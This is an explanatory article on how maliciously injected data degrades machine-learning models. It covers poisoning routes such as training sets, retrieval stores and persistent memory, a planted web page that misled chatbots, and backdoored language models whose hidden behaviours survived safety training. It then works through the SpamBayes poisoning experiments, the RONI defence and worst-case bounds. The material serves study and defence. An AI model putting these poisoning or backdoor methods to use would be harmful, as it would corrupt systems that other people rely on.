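# Why maliciously injected data can make a machine learning model's later outputs worse

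## What injected data is and how it can reach later outputs

Data poisoning means placing harmful data where a machine learning system will learn from it or read it, to change the system's later outputs. It works because these systems learn their behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from mail that people have marked as spam or not. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, most of them from the public web and almost none written by the company that builds the model. Researchers mounted the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2).

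Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried something similar as a joke. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to people who asked. He did not fool Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and he noted in the Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* that Google and ChatGPT sometimes added that the page might be a joke.

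A company needs far more than a day to retrain a large model, so web search is the more likely explanation. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the results to the model's input. The page had little traffic, but no other pages competed with it because the contest it described never happened.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

The claim that injected data makes later outputs worse rests on four smaller claims:

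1. Access: outsiders can get data into the system.
2. Uptake: the data changes what the model learns or reads.
3. Persistence: the change lasts until later requests.
4. Harm: the changed outputs are worse.

An attacker who wants to change a model's training will find access harder to get than the hot dog story suggests. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process, though they also list documented cases against chatbots, spam filters and malware detectors. Outsiders can more easily alter data collected from the web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large sets of web images with captions, by buying expired domains. Such collections are often lists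 of links, so whoever owns a domain now controls what later downloaders get from it. The demonstration shows only that an attacker could gain this access, not whether a model trained on the altered images would be any worse.

Injected data does not affect a model's outputs if a filter removes it before training, if honest data outweighs it, or if a search never returns the planted page. Once the data has had an effect, that effect ends if the operator deletes the page or retrains the model without the data. The effect can also be hard to remove. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which hidden behaviours in a pre-trained model survived both further training by its users and extra safety training.

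Injected data does not always make a model's outputs worse. New data is supposed to change outputs, and a model that answers differently after reading a correction has improved. Some poisoned models also misbehave only when the input contains a specific string of characters that no ordinary user would type.

### The routes

A model stores what it has learned in its weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights stay fixed, and answering a question does not change them. The model draws each answer $y$ at random from a probability distribution $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, which depends only on the weights and the input $x$.

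Suppose one user types a thousand lies into a chatbot with fixed weights and no stored text. The next user's answer is computed from the same weights $\theta$ and an input $x$ that contains none of the lies, so the lies don't change its probabilities. The first user can at most delay other users' answers by sending requests that take a lot of computation, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an energy-latency attack.

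So an outsider's text can reach another user's answer only if later training uses it to update $\theta$ or the software around the model copies it into $x$.

Injected data takes longest to reach a model's outputs when the model is trained from scratch, because the attacker must place the data before the developer collects it and then wait for the finished model. A language model's first and largest training stage is pre-training on general text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders contribute data to both stages. For post-training, developers often gather instructions and ratings from large numbers of people.

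When operators retrain a model periodically, an attacker can study the current version and target the next one. Operators retrain spam filters and malware detectors on newly received samples, and they retrain detectors that monitor industrial plants because sensor readings drift as equipment ages. In the real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collected, the attackers all made their poisoned samples after the model's first release and relied on later updates. Poisoned data takes effect even sooner when a model updates from user feedback. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in real time, lasted less than a day in 2016.

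The remaining routes do not change the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and adds what it finds to the model's input. *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, describes how an attacker can write a document so that it is always retrieved for one particular query. Persistent memory consists of notes that an assistant saves in one session and reads in later ones. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes these notes from earlier messages in the same thread, which the model rereads at every turn until the user starts a new thread.

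| Route | What the data changes | Whose later answers it can reach | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Weights | All users of the model and of products built on it | Usually a new model |
| Periodic retraining | Weights of the next version | All users of later versions | Retraining without the data |
| Updates from user feedback | Weights, sometimes within hours | All users after the update | Rolling the update back |
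| Retrieval store | Input, when a search returns the document | Anyone whose question brings it up | Deleting the document |
| Persistent memory | Input of later sessions | Usually one user; more if several share the memory | Deleting the note |
| Current conversation | Input of later turns | People in that conversation | Starting a new conversation |

Sources differ on which of these count as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as attacks on the training stage. They classify the poisoning of a retrieval store as indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants text in material that the model will read. The wider sense better suits a question about later outputs, so here poisoned data means data that someone places in a system's training set or stored text in order to change its later outputs. The distinction still matters for repair, because an operator can delete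 a document from a store in minutes, but removing a training document's influence from the model's weights takes retraining or one of the approximate methods that researchers call machine unlearning.

### General degradation and targeted harm

General degradation means lower accuracy or quality across ordinary inputs. For example, a poisoned spam filter might lose one legitimate message in ten, whoever sent it. Targeted harm means wrong outputs on chosen topics, inputs or prompts, with other outputs largely unchanged. In this case, the filter might lose every message from one particular company but otherwise work perfectly well.

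The NIST taxonomy makes nearly the same distinction, but by the attacker's objective. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to work against its intended purpose and produce the outputs the attacker wants. For poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues associate availability attacks with "indiscriminate degradation" on all samples and integrity attacks with errors on a small set of targets. A model that answers promptly but wrongly can count as an availability failure, on the reasoning that people stop using a filter if nobody can rely on its verdicts. A spam filter retrained on hostile mail can reach that point while still running without a fault.

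Other writers call general attacks "untargeted" or "indiscriminate". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also counts a loss of calibration as availability damage. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The NIST terms describe the attacker's goal, which may differ from the result. An attack on one topic can also affect outputs on other topics, and an attack meant to damage the whole model can have no effect, so "general degradation" and "targeted harm" are safer terms for measured results.

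Many targeted attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or pattern. Researchers check such a model's clean-data performance, which is its performance on honest test data without the trigger, and a successful backdoor hardly changes it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoor attacks as inducing targeted misbehaviour while preserving clean accuracy. Ordinary users are harmed only if they would use the trigger themselves or if the attacker can slip it into something they submit.

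Vassilev and colleagues point out that availability poisoning usually shows up in the standard metrics because it lowers them. Targeted attacks cause no significant drop, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls them harder to detect for that reason. An unchanged accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned. A backdoor's high success rate is also no evidence that the model has become worse at everything else.

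### How much poison

Experimenters report the amount of poison in two ways that are easy to confuse. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, $p$. The poison rate is their share of all training examples, $p/(p+h)$, where $h$ is the number of honest examples.

Even a low rate of injected data can mean a large number of injected items. In a collection of 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is 40,000 images. The numbers can be larger still for language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (weights) may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. To reach a rate of 0.01%, an attacker would have to insert 1.1 billion tokens, or 2.2 million documents of 500 tokens each.

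The size of their training sets protects the largest models if harm depends on the poisoning rate, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. Experimenters have already damaged answers to certain prompts with a few hundred documents. The rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. If 1% of all documents are poisoned and each is five times as long as the average clean one, they make up nearly 5% of the tokens.

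### Worse than what?

For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right. Language models often get a different score, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and each term in the sum is the log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. A higher perplexity is worse. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its statements are true, so a model can score well on ordinary text and still give a false answer to a question.

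A poisoned model's low score is, by itself, weak evidence that the poisoning caused its errors. Language models can produce false statements without any attack. Li and colleagues treat such hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, with causes such as noisy data and overfitting. Poisoning experiments can also lower accuracy by removing unpoisoned training data. Suppose a spam filter learns from 10,000 unpoisoned messages and sorts 97% of test mail correctly. If an experimenter replaces 2,000 of those messages with poisoned ones and accuracy falls to 93%, some of the loss may come from having fewer unpoisoned messages.

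The two effects can be separated with a matched control, a model trained in the same way on only the 8,000 honest messages that remain. If the control scores 96%, the poison lowered the score by three points and the missing mail lowered it by one. Careful experimenters also repeat both runs several times, since training involves chance and two runs on identical data rarely score exactly the same. A control is easier to run for a retrieval store, because the experimenter only has to ask the same question with and without the planted document.

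### Why malice differs from error

Every large data set contains mistakes, and models often cope with them. A wrong label has the same effect on a model whether an annotator entered it by mistake or an attacker entered it deliberately, but an attacker chooses wrong examples for their effect.

If 1,000 of a model's 100,000 training documents are false and the errors fall at random, about 1% of the documents on any subject are false, and the accurate 99% mostly outweighs them. But if one person writes all 1,000 about a subject that only 500 accurate documents cover, two thirds of the documents on that subject are false, even though false documents are still only 1% of the total.

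The general version is an optimisation problem. Write $H$ for the honest data, $P$ for the poisoned data and $\hat\theta(H \cup P)$ for the weights that training produces from both. Random errors are one arbitrary draw of $P$. The attacker looks for the worst one:

$$\max_{P}\; L\big(\hat\theta(H \cup P)\big)$$

where $L$ is the model's error on honest test data or, for targeted harm, on the inputs that the attacker cares about. Results on accidental noise therefore say little about the damage that the same amount of deliberate poison could do.

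Attackers can rarely solve this problem in full. Vassilev and colleagues note that optimisation-based attacks may require knowledge of the model and its training data, while flipping labels requires almost none but may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to reduce overall accuracy. Attackers often do not control the labels either. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning service, but its label comes from anti-virus signatures or other outside methods. Even so, an attacker can see what a filter rejects and submit something different, whereas accidental errors do not change in response to the filter.

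## A spam filter retrained on hostile mail

SpamBayes was a free spam filter that learned from its users' own mail, and by 2008 people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a stranger could make the filter useless just by sending its users email. SpamBayes is now outdated, but it learns by counting words, so a reader can use simple arithmetic to trace the damage from the injected message to the lost email.

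People had argued for years about whether anyone could poison such a filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' opinions tended to depend on what they sold. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, and a company that sold a word-counting filter claimed that it had little effect. Most of the attacks he reviewed padded a spam message with innocent words to get it delivered. A rarer kind targeted legitimate mail. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam that a filter learned from and was tested on. The filter's precision, the share of messages it labelled spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

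Graham-Cumming also tested his own attack, which flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word. He needed 341,700 of them, 97% of all the mail in the test, to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", although Nelson and colleagues later did far more damage with 101 attack messages.

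### How SpamBayes sorts mail

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. For each token $w$ it counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain it, and computes a raw score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word $w$. Scores range from 0 for a word that appears only in legitimate mail to 1 for a word that appears only in spam. A word that appears in 2% of the spam and 2% of the legitimate mail scores 0.5.

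A single sighting is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word. Nelson's 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the default settings as $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. A word seen once, in a spam message, therefore scores 0.75 instead of 1.

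When a new message $E$ arrives, SpamBayes picks out the tokens whose scores lie farthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the rest with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of separate statistical tests:

$$H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big), \qquad I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}$$

The sum runs over the $n$ chosen tokens, and $\chi^2_{2n}(\cdot)$ is the probability that a chi-square variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom is at most the value in brackets. The formula for $S(E)$ is the same except that $1-f(w)$ replaces $f(w)$. If most of the tokens look like spam, $H$ is near 1 and $S$ is near 0, so the message score $I$ is near 1.

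By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Either way the user has to sort them by hand, and a filter that labelled everything unsure would save no time. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat a legitimate message labelled unsure as nearly as bad as one labelled spam.

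### Why rare words turn first

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "mezzanine" appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and in no spam, so its raw score is 0. Then 101 hostile messages arrive that all contain "mezzanine", and the filter learns them as spam. There are now 5,101 spam messages, 101 of them with the word:

$$P_S = \frac{101/5101}{101/5101 + 20/5000} \approx \frac{0.0198}{0.0238} \approx 0.83$$

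The hostile messages also contain "meeting", which had already appeared in 50 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. Its score rises only from about 0.05 to 0.13, because the 101 new appearances equal about a tenth of its legitimate uses. For "mezzanine", the new appearances outnumber the 20 legitimate uses five to one. An attacker can therefore change a word's score more easily when the filter has little data about that word.

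Smoothing doesn't help much, because it only moderates scores based on a few messages, and the attacker sends a hundred. A word the filter has never seen starts at 0.5, where SpamBayes ignores it, but scores 0.995 after the same 101 messages. Nelson points out that the attacker faces a trade-off, because rare words are the easiest to shift but less likely to appear in future mail.

A legitimate message might have ten tokens that count toward its score, five as rare as "mezzanine" and five as common as "meeting". Before the attack, this message scores almost exactly 0 and reaches the inbox. After the attack, it scores about 0.4 and the filter labels it unsure. If all ten tokens are as rare as "mezzanine", the message scores about 0.99 after the attack and goes to the spam folder.

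The formula also shows that this filter responds to the share of hostile messages rather than their number, so a larger training set offers protection. In an inbox ten times as large, with the same word frequencies, "mezzanine" would appear in 200 legitimate messages, and 101 hostile messages would raise its score only to about 0.34. The attacker would need 1,010 to reach 0.83 again. Consistent with this, Nelson found in experiments that the same poison rate did about equal damage to filters trained on inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages.

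### What 101 messages did

Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send mail that the victim's filter will later learn from, for instance because an organisation retrains the filter every week on all the mail it receives. The attacker writes the body of each message but has little control over the header, and the hostile messages always enter the training data labelled as spam.

The spam label on these messages is correct, since they are unsolicited mail from a stranger. Careful labelling therefore gives no protection, because the damage comes from the ordinary words in correctly labelled messages. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, doubted that any but the most sophisticated users could tell whether a particular spam message might harm the filter.

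The mail came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a research collection of 92,189 emails built on the messages investigators obtained from the energy company Enron, with spam added. The researchers drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and split each into ten parts. They trained the filter on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They added the hostile messages without removing any honest ones, so the matched control was a filter trained only on the same honest mail.

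Each hostile message contained a very long list of words. One version used an English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack that contained every possible token. In his dissertation, Nelson added a shorter Usenet list and gave exact results for 101 hostile messages, which made up 1% of the messages. The last column below shows the size of the hostile mail when it made up 2% of messages.

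| Content of each hostile message | Legitimate mail labelled spam or unsure, at 1% of messages | Hostile tokens per honest token, at 2% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% | – |
| 90,000 frequent Usenet words | 37% | 6.4 |
| 25,000 frequent Usenet words | 19% | 1.8 |
| English dictionary, 98,568 words | 18% | 7 |

Nelson and colleagues had reported 36% for the longer Usenet list. A list of 25,000 words from Usenet did as much damage as a dictionary four times as long because Usenet posts contain the slang and misspellings that people actually use.

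Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, repeated the attack on inboxes of about 1,000 messages. The clean filter labelled 97% of legitimate mail correctly and caught 80% of spam. When 1% of messages were hostile and used the Usenet list, the filter labelled only 47% of legitimate mail correctly but caught 99% of spam. The filter would have seemed better to anyone who checked only how much spam it caught. It mislabelled more legitimate mail than it did with the larger inboxes, probably because a filter trained on only 1,000 messages has seen many words once or never.

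The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues report that at 204 hostile messages, 2% of the total, the hostile mail held roughly 6 to 7 times as many tokens as the entire original data set. It follows that an honest message averaged a little under 300 tokens and a hostile one had more than 300 times as many. When hostile mail was 1% of the messages, it therefore held about three quarters of the tokens. SpamBayes counts a word once for every message that contains it, however long the message is, so a single hostile message could shift 90,000 scores while an ordinary one shifted a few hundred.

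Messages that long ought to be easy to spot. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 Dalhousie report, proposed limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message (Mason 2008, *interesting paper*). Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the TREC corpus exceeded 5,000 tokens, so a limit would rarely affect honest mail there. Nelson considered size limits only a partial answer, since attackers could adapt to them and the corpus had lost many of the attachments that make real mail long.

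Mason also wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his own report. Nelson reproduced four real emails that he found suspiciously similar to these attacks. They were full of unusual words, and at least one had no sales pitch, but the resemblance doesn't establish what the senders wanted. Spammers later tried to skew Gmail's filter by a different method. The Berkeley result is best read as a measurement of what this learning method would do under attack. It applies only partly to filters such as SpamAssassin, which used the same kind of learner as one of several components.

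### Making one email disappear

The dictionary attack made the filter worse at handling legitimate mail in general, but an attacker may instead target a single email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid. The hostile messages then contain words the attacker expects in that email, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. These words are rare in most inboxes, and the messages can be of ordinary length because they don't need to include a whole dictionary.

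In the 2008 experiment, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of a target with a fixed probability. With 300 hostile messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the label changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 hostile messages and a 50% chance per word, the filter mislabelled 32% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but they would be 6% of the 5,000-message inbox used in the experiment.

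Nelson reports a much stronger effect in his dissertation. With 101 hostile messages in an inbox of 10,000, and an attacker who knew half of the target's words, the filter mislabelled the target more than 90% of the time. Nelson attributes the difference to two design changes: the simulated attacker knew exactly half of the words in every target, instead of a share that varied by chance, and every target had more than 100 tokens. He regards the newer figures as more accurate, but they come from fairly long emails, and a two-line note might be harder to block.

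Partial knowledge is enough because the scores of the words the attacker guesses rise far more than the scores of the others fall. Every hostile message adds one to $N_S$, so a word that the hostile messages omit appears in a slightly smaller share of spam, and its score falls slightly. If a word appears in 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages in the example inbox, 101 hostile messages without it lower its score from 0.5 to 0.495, whereas a guessed word's score can rise from 0 to 0.83.

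Nelson also tested the reverse attack, in which the attacker wants his own spam delivered. He inserted messages with harmless text but the same header as a later spam campaign, assuming that some users would mark them as legitimate. Without an attack, SpamBayes mislabelled about 10% of the campaign's spam. When hostile messages made up 1% of the training set, it mislabelled more than 80%, but filtered other mail almost as well as before. This attack requires users to accept unwanted mail as legitimate, and Nelson concedes that the case for it is less compelling. When he had the filter learn the same messages as spam, its error rate on ordinary spam still rose, to nearly 15%.

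### Reject On Negative Impact

The researchers' main defence ignores what a message looks like and measures what it does to the filter. They called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new message $Q$ that is a candidate for training, the defender does the following:

1. Draw a small training set $T$ and a separate quiz set from mail whose labels are already known.
2. Train one filter on $T$ and a second on $T$ plus $Q$.
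3. Run both filters on the quiz set and count how many messages each gets right.
4. Repeat with fresh samples and average the difference.
5. Leave $Q$ out of the training set if accuracy falls by more than a set amount.

A small $T$ makes the test sensitive. In an inbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, a single hostile message would raise the score of "mezzanine" from 0 to only about 0.05. In a training set with ten messages of each kind, where one legitimate message contains the word, one hostile message raises the score from 0 to 0.48.

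In the first trial, Nelson and colleagues tested each candidate message five times, using training sets of 20 messages and quiz sets of 50. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values rejected every dictionary message and no ordinary spam.

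RONI did not repeat that perfect score in a larger trial. Barreno and colleagues tested 1,000 non-attack messages and used the normal variation among known messages to set the cut-off at three standard deviations below the median change. RONI again rejected every dictionary message, each by more than five standard deviations, but it also rejected 2.8% of the legitimate messages and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. These false positives still reached the user, since RONI only controls which messages the filter learns from.

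Without an attack, a filter trained on the screened mail labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly, down from 97% without screening, and caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some non-attack messages makes the filter less accurate. The screened filter performed equally well under a dictionary attack, because none of the hostile messages got into its training set. When the attack used the longer Usenet list, the screened filter labelled 95% of legitimate mail correctly, compared with 47% for an unscreened filter.

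RONI did little against the attack on a single email. Barreno and colleagues ran 35 such attacks at a poison rate of 1% of messages, in inboxes of about 1,000, and measured how often the filter still labelled the target legitimate:

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled legitimate, no screening | Target labelled legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
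| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed 7% of the hostile messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed them all. The quiz set consists of past mail, and the target is a future email that may resemble none of it. A hostile message that makes the filter misclassify only that email leaves the quiz score almost unchanged. RONI probably caught more of the better-informed attacks because correct guesses increased their overlap with other people's mail. A larger quiz set from the same inbox would help only if it included something like the target.

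Screening also made training about 100 times as long in the researchers' unoptimised version, because the filter has to be trained several times for every message considered. RONI may also reject messages the filter needs to learn from, since the first examples of a new kind of spam differ from earlier spam and may share words with legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues mention this drawback but could not quantify it.

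### Moving the thresholds

In their other defence, Nelson and colleagues kept the hostile messages in the training set and changed the cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. If legitimate mail still scores lower than spam after the attack, new cut-offs could separate them.

To find the new thresholds, the defender trains a filter on half of the mail and uses it to score the other half. For each possible threshold $t$ he then computes

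$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam messages that score below $t$ and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of legitimate messages that score above it. Both are mistakes that a filter with a single cut-off at $t$ would make, and $g$ is the share of those mistakes that are missed spam. It rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ increases. The researchers put the lower threshold where $g$ is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90.

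With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, no matter how many dictionary messages it had learned from, and it labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when hostile messages made up only 1% of the inbox. The attack had pushed the scores of the two kinds of mail too close together for any pair of thresholds chosen in this way to separate them well. The user gets most legitimate mail back but has to sort through nearly all the spam by hand, which helps an attacker who wants his advertisements read.

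## How general accuracy falls as the share of bad data grows

Hostile messages made SpamBayes unusable when they were 1% of its training mail, but other learning systems lose hardly any accuracy at the same rate. The difference depends on how far each bad example can shift the model, how much honest data counteracts it, and whether the bad examples all push in the same direction. A model with a single weight is enough to demonstrate these three factors.

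### A model with one number

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and uses it to predict a quantity that is 0 in every honest example. An attacker adds examples in which the quantity is 10. Training picks the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss, where the loss on each example is half the squared error:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\theta^2}{2} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(\theta-10)^2}{2}$$

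Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. The training loss is lowest at the average of the training data, $\theta = 10\varepsilon$, so the loss on clean test data rises from 0 to $50\varepsilon^2$. At a poison rate of 1%, the model predicts 0.1 and its clean loss is 0.005. At 10%, it predicts 1 and its clean loss is 0.5. A tenfold increase in poison raises the clean loss a hundredfold because the loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small initial shift adds very little loss.

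The harm also grows with the distance between the poisoned examples and the clean data. If the attacker's examples have the value $M$ instead of 10, the clean loss is $M^2\varepsilon^2/2$. At a poison rate of 1%, raising $M$ from 10 to 1,000 increases the loss from 0.005 to 50. Nothing in the training method limits $M$, so even a single bad example can do as much damage as the attacker likes.

If a defender clips the data, replacing every value above $c$ with $c$, the loss can't exceed $c^2\varepsilon^2/2$. If he instead throws away every value above $c$, an attacker who knows the cut-off can put all his examples just below it and do almost the same damage. In this example the defender can make $c$ tiny without affecting the honest data, whose values are all 0. Real honest data vary, so a tight limit alters or discards unusual examples that the model needs.

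Accidental errors do much less damage here. If half of the bad examples have the value 10 and the other half −10, they cancel out and the model still predicts 0.

### The worst case

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Michael Kearns and Ming Li set a limit on what any learning method can promise. An attacker controls each training example with probability $\varepsilon$, knows how the learner works, and may choose any input with any label. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below

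$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The proof works by making the truth impossible to recover. Suppose that newsletters are one ninth of honest mail and that 10% of a spam filter's training examples are malicious. Honest newsletters then make up $0.9 \times 1/9$, or 10%, of all the training examples. If users regard newsletters as legitimate, the attacker fills his 10% with newsletters labelled spam. If users regard them as spam, he fills it with newsletters labelled legitimate. The training data is the same in both cases, with equal numbers of newsletters under each label, so more data of the same sort won't reveal which label is correct. Whichever label the filter gives newsletters, it will be wrong in one of the two cases, and will then misclassify 11% of honest mail.

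The limit is the ratio of poisoned examples to honest ones. It is just over 1% when 1% of all examples are poisoned, and it reaches 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, when one third are.

Kearns and Li's limit is for the worst case, meaning the worst combination of task, true answer and attacker. It doesn't imply that 10% poison lowers every classifier's accuracy by 11 points. Many tasks contain no large group of inputs whose labels an attacker can make ambiguous, and many attackers can't choose the labels. The limit also applies to the best possible learner. An ordinary one can do far worse, as the one-number model does when the poison is far from the clean data.

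### Film reviews and handwritten digits

Real data sets differ enormously in how much poisoned data they can tolerate. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the most damage any attacker could do to a simple classifier protected by a simple data filter. The work is old and its classifiers are far simpler than a language model, but it explains these differences well.

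The classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The filter removed any example too far from the centre of its own class, which is the average of that class's examples. It measured distance either in a straight line or along the line joining the two centres. In the main tests the filter used the true centres, which no real defender knows. The attacker knew the honest data, the filter and the training method.

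Testing one attack after another could never rule out a cleverer one, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a bound. Let $n$ be the number of honest examples, $r$ the number of poisoned examples per honest one, $\ell$ the loss on one example, and $F$ the set of all examples that the filter would accept. For any weights $\theta$, the worst training loss that an attacker can cause is at most

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; r \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

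The sum is the loss on honest data, and the last term assumes that every poisoned example is the most damaging one the filter would let through. The algorithm finds that example for the current model, adds it to the attack, updates the model and repeats. The lowest value of $U$ it reaches is an upper bound, and the examples it collects form a working attack. The true worst-case loss therefore lies between the loss this attack causes and the upper bound, provided that training and test losses are close and the filter removes little honest data that matters.

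Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, and to two sets of images. One set contained handwritten 1s and 7s, and the other, called Dogfish, contained photographs of dogs and fish.

| Data set | Honest examples | Features | Poisoned per 100 honest | Clean test error | Worst error found, true centres | Worst error found, centres from poisoned data |
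|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3 | 12% | 23% | – |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30 | 1% | 4% or less | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30 | 1% | 4% or less | 22% |

About 750 poisoned reviews, all of which passed the filter, raised the error on IMDB by 11 points, nearly doubling it. That increase is well above the 3% limit that Kearns and Li's formula gives for the best possible learner. On the image sets, raising the ratio of poisoned to honest examples to ten times that level had little effect, and the calculated bounds show that no attack could have pushed the error above about 7% for the digits or 10% for Dogfish.

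The digits form two tight, well-separated groups. An example labelled 7 has to look roughly like a 7 to pass the filter, so it can't pull the boundary far in the wrong direction. In the reviews, by contrast, most of the 89,527 words have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, and each reviewer uses a different small selection of them. Even genuine reviews therefore lie far from the centre of their class, and the filter has to tolerate large distances. Positive and negative reviews also share most of their vocabulary, so the two centres are close together.

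An invented example shows how this helps the attacker. If irrelevant features each vary by about 1 unit, an honest example with $d$ of them lies about $\sqrt{d}$ units from its centre, which is 10 units for 100 features and 100 units for 10,000. If the centres are 10 units apart in both cases, a filter that accepts typical honest examples lets the attacker move his examples by the distance between the centres when there are 100 features, and by ten times that distance when there are 10,000. The distance he can move them is $M$ in the one-number model, where ten times the distance meant a hundred times the harm.

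The last column of the table is closer to the situation of a real defender, who has to calculate the centres from data that already include the poison. This shifts the centres towards the poisoned examples, so the filter accepts examples it would otherwise have rejected. The error on the digits reached 40%, but this took a lot of poison. With up to 5 poisoned examples per 100 honest ones, both image sets remained safe even with centres calculated this way. A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that stronger attacks could defeat defences that clean the training data.

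### Language models trained on gibberish

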